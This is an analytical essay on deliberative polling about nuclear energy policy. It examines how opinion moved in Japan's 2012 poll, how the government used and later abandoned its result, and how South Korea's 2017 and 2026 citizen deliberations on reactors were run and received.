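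Sakita told the group that wanted a single-digit option that the committee had shortened the list to make discussion easier, and invited participants to propose the option if they thought it essential. Edahiro said she regretted that the committee hadn't kept one. The final questionnaire still offered only the original three options.

The verification committee also criticised the small groups. In some, a few people did most of the talking. Many groups relied on factual mistakes, which the moderators left alone because they may not correct participants under the method's rules. On Sunday the participants referred to the experts' comments from the day before more often than to the booklet. That gave considerable influence to eight experts whom the organisers had chosen in a rush. An early list of experts included nobody who favoured 15% until Sakita objected.

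The participants were fairly content. Seventy-three percent agreed that they had learned a lot from people with different positions, and 45% agreed strongly. Two-thirds thought the experts' answers were appropriate, but only 21% felt strongly about it.

### How opinion moved

Participants rated each of the three options from 0 to 10 by telephone in July (T1), on arrival (T2) and at the end (T3). To get a single headline figure, the organisers counted each person as supporting the option they rated highest, if they rated it 6 or more. The Asahi Shimbun's *Support for nuke-free Japan rises to 47% after voter discussions* (2012) describes the method. This table converts the published percentages into numbers of people.

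| Option supported | T1, by telephone | T2, on arrival | T3, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 93 (32.6%) | 117 (41.1%) | 133 (46.7%) |
| 15% | 48 (16.8%) | 52 (18.2%) | 44 (15.4%) |
| 20–25% | 37 (13.0%) | 38 (13.3%) | 37 (13.0%) |
| No single favourite | 107 (37.5%) | 78 (27.4%) | 71 (24.9%) |

Support for the zero option rose by 14 points, or 40 people. Nearly all of the net gain came from people who had started without a single favourite, while the totals for the other two options hardly changed. The final figure was 46.7% with a margin of error of 6 points, so support among an informed Japanese public could be anywhere from 41% to 53%. The poll therefore shows that the zero option was far ahead of either alternative, but not whether it would have had a majority.

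Chance can't easily explain the rise itself, because the same people answered each time. Even if all 93 original supporters of zero had left and 133 different people had replaced them, random movement among those 226 people would produce a net gain of at least 40 less than 1% of the time.

Many people switched options even though the totals for the other options stayed steady. Only 13 of the 48 people who backed 15% on the telephone still backed it on arrival, but 39 others had joined them, for a total of 52. Of the 38 who backed 20–25% on arrival, 14 had done so on the telephone. Opinions were somewhat more stable between arrival and the end. Half of the final supporters of 15% had backed it the day before, and 22 of the 37 final supporters of 20–25% had backed that option the day before.

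Some of this movement probably came from people making up their minds, and some from the near-random answering that Converse found in ordinary surveys. Either way, it included people who had already taken a side, not just undecided people shifting to the zero-nuclear option.

The headline figure also overstates the weekend's effect. Of the 40 people the zero-nuclear option gained, 24 had already moved to it by the time they arrived. They had received the booklet by then, but they had also lived through a month of hearings, protests and news about nuclear power. The organisers surveyed only the 285 participants again in August, so there is no control group to separate the booklet's effect from that of the month's events. Sugawara notes that the survey format also changed, from telephone in July to paper in August. It is easier to compare three options and give them different marks on paper.

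Sone's presentation includes a simpler measure, the share of participants who rated the zero option 6 or higher, regardless of how they rated the others. It was 60.0% in July, 60.4% on arrival and 67.4% at the end. Approval of the zero option therefore barely changed before the event, then grew by about 20 people in two days. Opinion of the alternatives did change before the event. The share rating the 15% option 6 or higher fell from 47.7% to 41.4%, and many people who had liked several options equally in July no longer did. The seven-point rise over the weekend is a better estimate of the effect of discussion than the better-known 14-point rise.

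Opposition also grew between July and the end of the event. The share who rated the 15% option below the midpoint rose from 22% to 32%, and the share against the 20–25% option rose from 45% to 57%.

Safety mattered most to participants. On the same scale of 0 to 10, their average rating of safety rose from 8.88 in July to 9.27 at the end, and stable supply rose from 7.66 to 8.05. The rating for cost barely changed, from 6.13 to 6.18, and preventing global warming fell from 7.10 to 6.80. When the organisers asked which of the four mattered most, 81% chose safety, up from 68%, while 16% chose stable supply, 2% cost and 1% global warming. Officials had expected people to move to the 15% option once they heard that going without nuclear power could slow the economy, raise bills and increase carbon emissions.

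### Why support for zero grew

Fishkin, who supervised the poll, thought the participants had learned. His *Supervisory Committee Report* describes the dialogue as balanced and reports a regression in which concern for safety was the main driver of the shift to zero. He gave most weight to the fact that participants also accepted energy saving and renewable power, the policies that would make zero feasible. He added that few of the roughly 70 deliberative polls held by then could have handled such an emotional subject, and praised the quality given the time available. He is not a neutral judge of his own method, but the rise in approval over the weekend fits his account.

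The evidence that participants accepted the burden is weaker than it sounds, because many had accepted it before they came. In the telephone survey, 45% of them gave the strongest possible support to promoting renewables and energy saving even at higher cost, compared with 29% of those who did not attend. A regression on safety found that people who cared more about safety liked the zero-nuclear option more. One would expect this whether or not they had read the booklet, so it does not show whether they had learned anything about reactors.

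The last questionnaire may also have come too early to measure everything participants learned. That August, independent organisers ran a similar forum with 57 residents of Kawasaki. One of them, an office worker, began by thinking the economy was more important than energy policy, and her views had hardly changed by the end. Over the next few months, she moved towards supporting zero nuclear power while watching television programmes about countries that had given it up.

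Sone offered a bleaker explanation. In *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll*, he wrote that the public could find no reliable authority on the points that mattered, and he called the situation "anomie", in which nobody trusted even the nuclear specialists. The telephone survey supports his account. Only 17% of the 6,849 respondents trusted what nuclear experts told them about energy, 11% trusted the media, 7% the government and 5% the power companies. The government was partly responsible for this distrust. According to the Asahi Shimbun's *'Deliberative polling' planned for Japan's energy policies* (2012), it turned to deliberative polling because people had lost faith in its earlier methods, including "town meetings" where critics said the questions were staged.

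Distrust can motivate a deliberation but also undermine it. In *Trust gaps in energy transitions*, Mah, Cheung, Sone and colleagues (2021) studied this poll and distinguished between distrust of information, of motives and of competence. They concluded that such trust gaps may damage the quality of the discussion, and that deliberation does not guarantee a more legitimate policy.

At Keio, one participant said they didn't know whether to believe the booklet. In the small groups, people said they suspected the government would decide how to treat the result after seeing it. They had some reason to, because the government had announced no mandate. The verification committee didn't expect the government to promise to obey the poll, but thought it could at least have said in advance which meeting would consider the result and when.

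Distrust could be a reasonable basis for choosing zero. The official cost of nuclear power had just risen by half, and an accident that the authorities had treated as nearly impossible had happened. People who can't believe any estimate of the likelihood of another accident have a fair reason to avoid the worst outcome. Even Sunstein accepts this when nobody can estimate the probability. But distrust was already high in July, so it better explains why safety dominated from the start than why approval of zero rose over the weekend. Sone told reporters that the discussions had failed to convince many participants that nuclear plants were safe.

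The remaining possible explanation is the set of options. Zero by 2030 was the only one that expressed the view of people who put safety first and wanted nuclear power to end. Sone conceded that the 15% option had sent only a weak message. Almost half of the 44 people who ended up supporting the 15% option also rejected nuclear power in the long run, and the government later counted them to reach a 54.1% majority for leaving it. No option matched their position, so they had to choose one that might have meant the opposite.

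The rating scale gave participants some protection from the three-option menu, since they could mark down every option, and 71 of them finished with no single favourite. The growing opposition to the 15% option also suggests that people were turning against the compromise, and weren't choosing zero simply for lack of a better option. If the menu was meant to steer them to the middle, as e-shift believed, it failed.

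The options on a questionnaire can still distort its results without anyone intending it. On Sunday morning Tanaka, the firmest supporter of nuclear power on the panel, told the participants that Japan might do without it in 40 or 45 years, and Nishioka said this was technically possible by 2050. Half an hour after the panel's last answer, the participants filled in a questionnaire that had no option for a phase-out on either timescale. Some of the 133 would surely have chosen one, as would some of the 44, but we can't tell from their answers how many.

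## What Japan's governments did with the result

The government spent the six weeks after the poll deciding, largely in public, what to do with the result. By 19 September, ministers had set a goal of ending nuclear power but had avoided binding themselves to it.

### A week to interpret the numbers

Motohisa Furukawa, the minister for national policy, appointed eight specialists in public opinion, law and the media to a review panel. It met on 22, 27 and 28 August, and the government streamed the meetings online. One member, Sone, had run the poll and so was helping to judge his own work. Another, Tadashi Kobayashi, had led the poll's independent verification committee.

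Participants in the Review Panel on the National Discussion disagreed about how much weight to give the poll's results. According to the minutes (2012), the survey researcher Masao Matsumoto pointed out that only about 2% of the people reached by telephone had attended, and that the independent forum in Kawasaki had drawn about the same share. He thought the method selected an unusual 2% who were willing to debate, and asked what the government would do for the other 98%.

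Kobayashi objected that landline calls had missed many young people, who would have to live with the decision. Only 14 participants were in their twenties. He saw no good reason to exclude teenagers either, since people can leave school at 15, work and pay taxes.

Sone replied that participants and non-participants had held almost the same opinions on the three options. This overstated the similarity, because participants had favored the zero option more from the start. He answered the charge that forceful speakers had swayed their groups by citing the 61% of participants who said members of their group had taken part about equally, which is only a modest majority.

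Officials, not the panel, drafted the conclusions, and they told the members that the government alone was responsible for the text. Matsumoto replied that the experts therefore bore no responsibility for its interpretations. Furukawa published the final version under his ministerial title on 4 September, so the well-known finding that most Japanese wanted to leave nuclear power was a minister's interpretation of the evidence, which eight experts had commented on.

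In his report, Furukawa concluded that at least a majority of the public wanted a society that did not depend on nuclear power. He also concluded that people disagreed or were undecided about how fast to get there, and that about half had some worry about reaching zero by 2030. He admitted that the National Discussion had been short of time and that the public hadn't known how the government would use the results.

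The poll's contribution to that majority comes from adding some supporters of the 15% option to the supporters of zero. Furukawa's slides for his fellow ministers show that 48% of the people who approved of the 15% option thought Japan should not use nuclear power. That option was the single favourite of 15.4% of participants at the end, and 48% of 15.4% is 7.4%. Adding the 46.7% for zero gives 54.1%, or about 154 of the 285 people. The margin of error is 6 points, so the share among an informed public could be anywhere from 48% to 60%, and the poll alone can't establish a majority.

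The 7.4% also needs care because the 48% on the slide describes 115 people who approved of the 15% option, most of whom liked another option at least as well. The calculation doesn't appear in Furukawa's report. He argued more loosely that zero and 15% together had about 70% support in the poll, and that a majority would remain without those who wanted to keep some reactors. The figures for single favourites add up to only 62%, and he didn't explain the difference.

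Two checks suggest that his conclusion is sounder than his arithmetic. The first adjusts for the share of women, who were a third of the participants. By the end, 56 of the 94 women had zero as their single favourite, compared with 77 of the 191 men. If half the participants had been women, support for zero would have been about 50% instead of 46.7%. That adjustment partly offsets the extra enthusiasm for zero among people who chose to attend.

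The second check uses the twelve media polls on Furukawa's slides. If 48% of the people who chose the 15% option in those polls also wanted to give up nuclear power eventually, the total in favour of leaving ranges from 51% to 63%, a majority in every poll. The 48% is the weak point because it comes from people who had just spent a weekend on the subject. If the share among ordinary respondents was a third, the lowest total would fall to 44%.

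### Comments, polls and protests

The deliberative poll was one of several signals that reached ministers that summer, and they did not agree with one another.

| Source | People | Zero | 15% | 20–25% | Other or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comments | 89,124 comments | 87% | 1% | 8% | 4% |
| Applicants to speak at hearings | 1,542 | 68% | 11% | 16% | 5% |
| Audience questionnaires at hearings | 1,276 | 35% | 2% | 6% | 57% |
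| Twelve media polls | 1,000–2,000 each | 29–49% | 29–54% | 10–19% | 5–15% |
| Deliberative poll, at the end | 285 | 47% | 15% | 13% | 25% |

The media polls contradicted each other. Kyodo, the Mainichi and the Yomiuri all polled on the weekend of 11–12 August. One found the zero option ahead of the 15% option by 42% to 34%, another found the 15% option ahead by 54% to 31%, and the third found them tied at 38%. The wording and order of the questions differed, and many respondents were probably choosing between percentages they had never thought about. Over the summer, the zero option came first in six of the twelve polls and the 15% option in five, so ministers could have cited polls in support of either.

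The written comments were overwhelmingly against nuclear power, and about eight in ten demanded an immediate end to it. But the writers were not a random sample. Philip White's *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* attributes most of the response to the anti-nuclear network e-shift, whose members used the Friday protests, the internet and social media to urge people to comment in their own words. White, who had worked for a Japanese anti-nuclear organisation, notes that the comments were not copies of a standard text. Writing one's own comment takes more effort than signing a form letter, so the comments are good evidence of strong feeling, but they can't show how widespread it was.

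Governments usually dismiss protesters as unrepresentative of the public. When crowds surrounded Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi's offices in 1960 over a security treaty with the United States, he said he had to listen to the silent majority. In June 2012 reporters asked Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda about the crowd outside his residence, and he said it was making a lot of noise. Many people took this as contempt, although he may not have meant it that way.

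In his report, Furukawa acknowledged that the comments and hearings could not represent the whole country. But he saw the 77,000 comments favoring zero nuclear power and the weekly demonstrations as signs of distrust of the government and anxiety about reactors, and he called dispelling these the highest priority.

He did not explain how the poll supported this reading, but the connection is clear. The participants had not come forward to campaign, and they had heard from engineers who wanted to keep reactors, yet they still ended up with safety as their main concern and zero as their most popular choice. The protesters therefore seemed to be the most vocal part of a much larger group. The poll supported the protest's direction more than its urgency, though. It never offered immediate closure as a separate option, and fewer than half of the participants ended up with zero by 2030 as their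 single favourite.

### From zero to "taking into account"

The ruling Democratic Party of Japan set up its own committee to agree a policy. Its chairman, Seiji Maehara, was thought to favour keeping nuclear power, and its vice-chair, Kiyomi Tsujimoto, firmly opposed it. Naoto Kan, who had been prime minister during the accident, advised the committee. The members began their report of 6 September with the worst case, recalling that people inside the government had at one stage envisaged evacuating 30 million people from the Tokyo region. They argued that Japan had to build its energy system with that risk in mind.

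The party proposed that the government use every policy resource to make zero nuclear power possible "in the 2030s". In practice this meant by 2039, up to nine years later than the option that participants had rated. Kondo Shoichi, a member of parliament who opposed nuclear power, told White that even that morning, powerful figures in the party had still wanted 15% by 2030. Kan said he had fought for the word "zero" because a 15% share could climb back to 20% or 30%. He also hoped that setting an exit date would stop manufacturers from investing in reactors.

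Three groups pressed the government over the following week. Industry had been objecting since July. The steel federation complained that electricity prices might more than double under the options, which was like telling companies that melt scrap in electric furnaces to close. The electric power companies wanted a nuclear share of at least 20–25%.

Aomori prefecture had the most leverage. It hosts the Rokkasho plant, which is meant to reprocess spent reactor fuel by separating out the plutonium and uranium for reuse. Aomori had accepted the country's spent fuel on the promise that it would never become the final dump. If Japan gave up reactors, it would have little reason to reprocess the fuel, which might then stay in Aomori for good. The prefecture threatened to send the fuel back to the power stations and to refuse waste that Japan was obliged to take back from Britain and France. The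 British and French governments then raised the matter with the Japanese government.

American reactor makers depended on Japanese companies, and the United States worried that without those companies Russia and China might come to dominate the industry. Some American officials also feared that Japan would keep separating plutonium, which can be used in weapons, with no reactors left to burn it.

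Ministers met to adopt the strategy on 14 September, from 16:30 to 16:49 according to the minutes. The Energy and Environment Council's *Innovative Strategy for Energy and the Environment* (2012) kept the goal of zero nuclear power in the 2030s and set three rules. No reactor would run for more than forty years, reactors would restart only after the new regulator had confirmed their safety, and no new reactors would be planned.

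The same ministers promised Aomori that reprocessing would continue. They also dropped the party's proposals to reconsider the fuel cycle and the export of nuclear technology. White points out that the National Discussion had focused on the nuclear share in 2030, so there was little public pressure behind either subject. The question chosen in June therefore affected which parts of the policy survived in September.

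The rules didn't fit the goal either. Friends of the Earth Japan protested that the government had said reactors already under construction would go ahead. Under the forty-year rule, a reactor finished in 2015 could run until 2055, well after the 2030s. The ministers also said that the path would be long and not straight, and that they would constantly re-examine it. Noda defended this in remarks on the Prime Minister's Office's *Energy and Environment Council* (2012) page, saying he wanted a firm direction without "excessively restricting future decisions" and thought it irresponsible to make a final judgement about a future nobody could foresee.

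Revising a strategy as circumstances change is a reasonable way to run an energy policy over twenty years. But it made this strategy easy to abandon, because almost any change would count as a reason to revise it.

The last step was a decision by the full Cabinet on 19 September, and accounts of it conflict. In his summary for *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll*, Sone wrote that the Cabinet "made a decision according to the recommendation". White says the Cabinet left the strategy's status unclear, and that many people thought it had become a mere reference document. Nuke Info Tokyo's *The Innovative Strategy for Energy and Environment and its future*, an article in an anti-nuclear newsletter, says the Cabinet adopted the strategy with a rider.

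White is right on the legal point, because the Cabinet did not adopt the strategy. In the Japanese text, the Cabinet resolved to carry out "future energy and environment policy" taking the strategy into account, in discussion with local governments and other countries, and with constant review. According to ATOMICA (2013), an online encyclopaedia of nuclear energy, the government had originally planned to adopt the strategy by Cabinet decision but held back because of opposition to the zero goal. Sone's sentence can be defended only in the loose sense that the Cabinet referred to the strategy and did not reject it.

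Even so, on 19 October officials in the prime minister's national policy unit drew up a plan to start carrying out the strategy at once, with deadlines for a green energy roadmap and other measures. Ken'ichi Shimomura, an official who helped draft the strategy, argued that any later policy that ignored the goal would breach the Cabinet decision. He read the flexible second half of the decision as leaving the final choice to citizens.

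### How far the public moved the policy

White concludes, mostly from interviews, that the National Discussion and the protests together shifted the government from 15% to zero. Kan said the demonstrations had a big effect on politics, and other Democratic Party politicians agreed that the discussion and the protests had been very influential. Only Shimomura told White outright that without them the government would have chosen 15%.

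Shimomura was well placed to know, since he worked in the prime minister's public relations office, but he was not neutral, and people who run a consultation tend to believe that it mattered. He was a former journalist whom Kan had brought into government, he had moderated the review panel, and he had helped write the strategy whose origins he was describing.

Other evidence points the same way, though. Before the discussion, officials expected 15% to win, and in May the environment minister, Goshi Hosono, had said that 15% could be a base. But White found no settled party consensus for it, and Kan had formed a group that spring to plan a nuclear exit. The protests and the discussion therefore strengthened one side of an existing argument within the party. E-shift had little reason to be generous, since it condemned the strategy as a retreat from immediate closure, but it still said the National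 Discussion had made the public's wishes visible and moved the government.

The deliberative poll's own contribution is harder to determine. On 6 August, the day after the poll ended, Noda said he was asking ministers to study what would happen if Japan reduced nuclear power to zero. The organisers didn't publish their report until later that month, so their findings can't explain his request. Shimomura connects the request to the protests. Kondo thought the official process had a large direct effect because it produced statistics, while the crowds had a large psychological one, and he couldn't say which was greater. I think the protests made zero nuclear power a conceivable policy and the poll gave it credibility, but nobody has evidence that could cleanly separate the two effects.

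The shift was also smaller than it may seem. The forty-year rule would still have left nuclear power at about 15% in 2030, so for that year the strategy was close to the option officials had preferred all along, though the government now promised to go on to zero. Tomohito Ihara, one of the officials who ran the discussion, told White that the strategy was a fair reading of the result because the public hadn't clearly shown that half of it wanted zero by 2030. The poll's figures support his claim about the public.

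### The reversal

The Democratic Party lost the December 2012 general election heavily to the Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed Japan for most of the postwar period. Shinzo Abe, the new prime minister, called zero nuclear power in the 2030s unrealistic and promised to review the energy strategy from scratch.

Abe's government closed the national policy unit and gave energy policy back to the industry ministry. It replaced the committee that had drafted the three options, and most of the nuclear critics lost their seats. The new review, which opened in March 2013, started from the pre-accident plan of June 2010 because that plan was still legally in force. Officials didn't give the members the strategy or any document from the National Discussion. Industry ministry officials also told campaigners that no Cabinet decision had confirmed the strategy, a claim that was true only in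 a narrow sense and suited the ministry.

Toshimitsu Motegi, the industry minister, seems to have mentioned the poll once, indirectly, when he said he would rather listen carefully to various opinions than use "some type of yes/no questionnaire". The poll had used a very different kind of questionnaire. His ministry published its own draft plan on 6 December 2013, took written comments for a month that included the New Year holiday, and held no public hearings.

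The new plan, which the Cabinet approved on 11 April 2014, described nuclear power as an important "base-load" source, meaning one that runs steadily to meet minimum demand. The government still promised to reduce dependence on reactors as far as possible, but gave no figure. In 2015 it set a target of 20–22% of electricity for 2030. The plan that the Cabinet approved in February 2025 dropped the promise to reduce dependence and aimed for about 20% in 2040. This target is close to the option that 37 of the 285 poll participants preferred.

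### Why the result did not last

One explanation is that the government had not promised in advance to follow the result. This probably mattered in September 2012. If ministers had told the public in June that they would write its answer into the Basic Energy Plan, the legal document that governs energy policy, they would have found it harder to stop at "taking into account". South Korea's government promised to comply before its citizens met in 2017. But a promise from Noda's Cabinet would not have bound Abe's. It would have made reversal politically harder, and Abe would at least have had to explain why he was overruling the public. Without one, he could act as if the public had never been consulted.

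A second explanation is that the process was rushed. Opponents of the result did use the faults of the process against it. In August the Yomiuri newspaper warned readers not to take the surveys too seriously, and the head of a nuclear information body complained that the discussion had been too short. White thinks these faults helped nuclear supporters challenge the outcome.

The poll's flaws don't seem to have been decisive for the new government, however. If ministers had objected mainly to its quality, they would probably have criticised it in detail or held a better one. They did neither, and their own consultation was weaker by any standard they could have applied to the poll. They would probably have ignored a flawless poll too.

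The third explanation, the change of government, fits the timing best. The goal survived the autumn in a weakened form, and the new government dropped it within months of the election. But nuclear policy didn't decide that election, so the result doesn't show that voters wanted the reversal. The Democratic Party was unpopular for many other reasons, the Liberal Democrats had kept their position on reactors vague, and exit polls showed that a majority of voters still wanted a phase-out. In September 2014, nearly 60% of respondents to a Mainichi poll opposed restarting reactors.

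Before the election, though, the same Democratic Party government had already moved the deadline back, kept reprocessing and withheld full Cabinet approval, all in less than two weeks and under pressure from industry, Aomori and foreign governments. White thinks that with another term it might have written the phase-out into the Basic Energy Plan, while the nuclear industry kept fighting it.

The rush did the most harm by leaving ministers little time to replace the 2010 plan. Because the options had arrived late, ministers agreed on a strategy only in mid-September, and they lost power three months later with the 2010 plan still in force. With a few more months, they might have replaced it. Abe's government would still have been entitled to change the new plan, but it would have had to repeal a phase-out openly.

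## How governments responded in South Korea, Texas and South Australia

Moon Jae-in was elected president of South Korea in May 2017 after pledging to phase out nuclear power and scrap two part-built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, near the south-eastern city of Ulsan. That July his government paused construction for three months and asked a few hundred citizens whether to finish the reactors. Moon promised to follow their answer "no matter what", a commitment Japan's ministers had avoided making about their own country's poll five years earlier. The citizens voted to finish the reactors, and Moon let construction resume.

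### A promise to obey

Moon turned to citizens because cancelling the reactors had become expensive and unpopular. The project was 28.8% complete overall, but construction was only 10.4% complete, according to Jang (2017), in *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate*. The state-run Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power and its partners had already spent about $1.4 billion, and Jang puts the total loss from cancelling at $2.3 billion. Local people had expected jobs and payments from the project. Maintaining the site and equipment during the pause cost about 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

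According to Participedia, an online database of public participation, the commission in charge of the process recruited its sample by surveying about 20,000 people, balanced by region, sex and age. Of these, 5,981 said they would take part. The commission drew 500 of them, matching the larger survey on sex, age and opinion about the two reactors. Of the 500, 478 came to an orientation day and 471 stayed to the end.

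The sampling in South Korea was considerably better than in Japan, where participants had leaned towards zero nuclear power from the start. The Korean commission had about twelve volunteers for each place, so it could correct for a lean of that kind, but not for other factors that lead people to volunteer.

Participants then had a month to study. They had 15 days to read a 70-page sourcebook, about twice the time Japan's participants had for their booklet. Each camp wrote its own chapter, and half the copies had the chapters in reverse order. Experts checked the chapters' figures but not their arguments. Participants also had 11 video lectures, which 92% of them followed, and both camps answered questions online.

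In mid-October the participants met for three days in Cheonan. They held four discussions in groups of nine or ten, and each group put one question to each camp. The speakers had two minutes to answer, two to rebut the other side and one to reply to the rebuttal. This exposed weak answers better than the format at Keio University in 2012, where the experts had hardly engaged with one another's answers. But participants complained, as some observers had in Japan, that an hour was too short for everyone to speak, and that they spent much of it drafting the question.

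The commission surveyed participants four times. It left the question about the reactors out of the second survey, at the orientation. In the fourth it asked the question twice, the second time without an undecided option.

| Survey | Finish the reactors | Cancel them | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, by telephone, August–September | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Second, at the orientation, 16 September | not asked | not asked | not asked |
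| Third, on arrival at the forum, 13 October | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| Fourth, at the end, 15 October | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| Fourth, forced choice | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

Both sides gained as undecided people made up their minds, but the side that wanted to finish the reactors gained almost twice as much. The head of the commission told reporters that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views, according to Jung's *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*. The 19-point margin was far larger than the sampling error, which the commission put at 3.5 points. The commission had no control group, but ordinary polls by Gallup Korea were a rough substitute. They showed the public split almost evenly throughout those months, so news coverage alone is unlikely to have produced the shift.

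In September the delegation for resuming construction (2017) complained that the contest was unfair because the commission had asked the government to stop state research institutes and the reactor company from campaigning, while the government went on publicising its nuclear phase-out. Commentators also criticised the government for stopping construction before the deliberation, which they thought put pressure on participants to vote for cancellation. Any such pressure cannot have decided the result, since the participants voted to finish construction.

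The commission announced the result on 20 October, and Moon accepted it two days later. The opposition demanded an apology for the cost of the pause. A writer who supported the phase-out also criticized Moon in the December 2017 issue of the magazine Epi, in an essay that The Dissolve published in partnership with Epi. The writer argued that voters had elected Moon on a clear promise and that he avoided his responsibility as an elected leader by handing the decision to 471 people.

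The criticism complicates the idea that Moon gave up his campaign promise out of deference to the public, because he could have used either result. The vote released him from an expensive promise and let him say that citizens had asked him to break it. The opposite vote would have helped him justify cancelling the reactors, which one environmental campaigner quoted in the essay had assumed was the government's aim.

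### Why the same citizens wanted less nuclear power

The commission also asked participants about the future of nuclear power in general. Of the 471, 53.2% wanted to reduce it, 35.5% wanted to keep it at the same level and 9.7% wanted to expand it. Jang found the outcome ironic and wrote that a majority supported both restarting construction and scaling down nuclear power. The essay in The Dissolve called the two answers contradictory and also assumed that most participants gave both.

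The published shares don't show how many participants wanted both to finish the reactors and to reduce nuclear power. If 59.5% wanted the reactors finished and 53.2% wanted less nuclear power, at least 12.7% must have wanted both, but the overlap may not have been much larger. Nearly everyone who voted to cancel the reactors presumably also wanted less nuclear power. If so, they made up most of the majority for reduction, and the votes of about 60 or more participants who wanted the reactors finished made it a majority.

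Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, sees no contradiction in the answers of the 60 or so people who wanted both to finish two reactors and to move away from nuclear power. In Isozaki's interpretation, participants cared most about safety but judged that the country could not replace nuclear power immediately, so finishing the reactors was the practical course. Isozaki inferred this from the survey results, since the commission had not asked people how they reconciled the two answers.

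The essay in The Dissolve prefers a psychological explanation, that people tend to avoid extreme options. Ko Haksoo, a legal scholar at Seoul National University, had warned that the questionnaire invited this. Finishing the reactors while backing the phase-out gave something to each side. But that tendency alone should have led people to favour keeping nuclear power at its current level, the middle answer to the second question, and only about a third did.

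The essay also blames the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of money already spent. This is only partly fair. The $1.4 billion was gone whatever the citizens decided, but participants could reasonably consider that cancelling would have added further losses and that finishing a part-built reactor costs less than starting a new one.

In another study, *Compensation to Local Residents*, Kim and Yim (2018), nuclear engineers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), examined what participants wrote in the final survey about which measures should follow if the reactors were finished, and which if they were cancelled. The study is sometimes taken to show that the last speech participants heard explains the majority for less nuclear power, but its claim is narrower.

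Kim and Yim sorted the answers by keyword and found 189 mentions of local residents, companies and land, the third most common subject. This surprised them because the materials had hardly covered it. The only mention they found in the video lectures lasted about five seconds. But in the presentation just before the final survey, a speaker for cancellation had described villagers near the Wolseong reactors who had camped in protest for years, demanding that the state relocate them. Kim and Yim concluded that recency bias, the extra weight people give to whatever they heard last, had shaped the answers.

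The distribution of the answers casts doubt on this. The speech was about people who suffer because reactors exist, so it should have made participants ask for compensation if the reactors were finished. Participants mentioned compensation for residents 19 times in the answers about finishing the reactors and 71 times in the answers about cancellation, where they also mentioned compensation for local companies 26 times. A simpler explanation is that cancelling the project would have taken jobs and promised money from the area, and participants thought, without needing the speech, that someone should make up the loss.

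Recency bias is an even weaker explanation for the majority in favor of less nuclear power in general. If a closing speech against the reactors had swayed participants, it would probably have moved votes on the reactors themselves, but about three in five of those who made up their minds during the forum chose to finish building them. The keyword counts fit Isozaki's account better. Renewable energy was the second most common subject, with 116 mentions, even in the answers that assumed the reactors would be finished.

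Kim and Yim's practical advice still stands, since nobody checks the claims in a closing speech. The commission had already addressed the effect of order in the sourcebooks by reversing the chapters in half of them. It could also have split the participants into two groups and reversed the order of the closing speeches for one group, which would have measured the effect directly.

Builders could restart work on the reactors within weeks. Moon's promise had covered only that question, and opponents of the phase-out complained that the commission had exceeded its brief by recommending a reduction in nuclear power at all. Moon adopted the recommendation, which 53.2% of participants had supported and which agreed with his own policy, and ruled out new reactors. Yoon Suk-yeol, a conservative, won the presidency in March 2022 and reversed the phase-out that summer, less than five years after Moon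 adopted the recommendation.

Construction continued after the restart, but it is taking far longer than anyone told the participants. The two reactors, now called Saeul 3 and 4, were originally due to be running by the end of 2019. Saeul 3 should now enter service in the first half of 2027 and Saeul 4 in the first half of 2028.

### South Korea's second attempt

Lee Jae-myung's government, which succeeded Yoon's, has used both ordinary polling and deliberation on nuclear power within a single year. In January 2026 it confirmed two large new reactors that Yoon's government had planned for completion by 2038. Before deciding, it held two policy debates, on 30 December and 7 January, and commissioned polls from two companies, according to World Nuclear News' *Plans for two new reactors confirmed by South Korea* (2026). Asia Business Daily reported that 69.6% of respondents in one poll and 61.9%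 in the other wanted the plan to go ahead. Most respondents had not studied the question, which involves decades of reactor operation and the waste that follows.

Demand for electricity then became a much larger issue. In June the government announced huge projects in semiconductors and artificial intelligence, and in August planners raised their forecast of 2040 demand from advanced industries and data centres to about 36 gigawatts, the output of 26 large reactors. In September the government announced a three-month deliberation on the role of nuclear power. It would be the country's fourth on a nuclear question, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026). In 2020 civic groups in Ulsan boycotted a deliberation about storing spent fuel at Wolseong, according to Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee*.

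The new commission began work in October with a much weaker mandate than the 2017 commission had. Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported that the government would "refer to" the result when drawing up its electricity plan for 2026–2040. In another change, the commission decided to ask participants for a lower and an upper limit on nuclear power's share of electricity, rather than whether they were for or against it, the Segye Ilbo reported on 22 October.

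A range avoids one fault of Japan's menu, which had no option between zero and 15%, but someone has to combine 300 ranges into one. If half the participants wanted 10–20% and half wanted 40–50%, their average limits would be 25% and 35%, a range that nobody had chosen. The government could then pick any figure inside it. The amount of electricity that a percentage represents also depends on total demand, and the August forecast had just multiplied the demand expected from advanced industries by six.

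Both sides objected before the citizens met. Environmental groups refused to nominate experts, calling the process a way to justify nuclear expansion. About thirty experts published a protest in the magazine Hankyoreh 21 (2026) against a commission they said had a predetermined answer. Kang (2026), in *The Illusion of Nuclear Deliberation*, contrasted the twenty days allowed for gathering opinions with 100,000 years of responsibility for contamination.

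The commission had nine expert advisers, of whom three favoured expanding nuclear power, three favoured reducing it and three were neutral. On 23 November the three who favoured expansion suspended their participation. One of them, Jeong Yong-hoon of KAIST, had welcomed the 2017 result as a message to Moon to reconsider his policy.

The dispute was over the deliberation's time horizon, which ended in 2040, as Hankyoreh 21's *Nuclear Deliberation Breaks Down* (2026) explains. The government allows nearly fourteen years to plan and build a large reactor, and the last six of the same design took more than sixteen on average, so a reactor approved now would probably miss 2040. Chung Bum-jin, another of the three, argued that the previous plan had already fixed everything up to 2038, so a deliberation that stopped at 2040 could settle only two more years.

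The commission first planned to ask for shares in both 2040 and 2050. It dropped the 2050 question after the reduction side objected that no official forecast of demand in that year existed. When Hankyoreh 21 asked Chung whether anyone could give a share for 2050 without such a forecast, he conceded the point and blamed the commission for asking for the figure. As a compromise, the commission offered to ask only whether nuclear power should grow, stay level or shrink by 2050. The reduction side rejected that too, saying a government ten years from now should decide.

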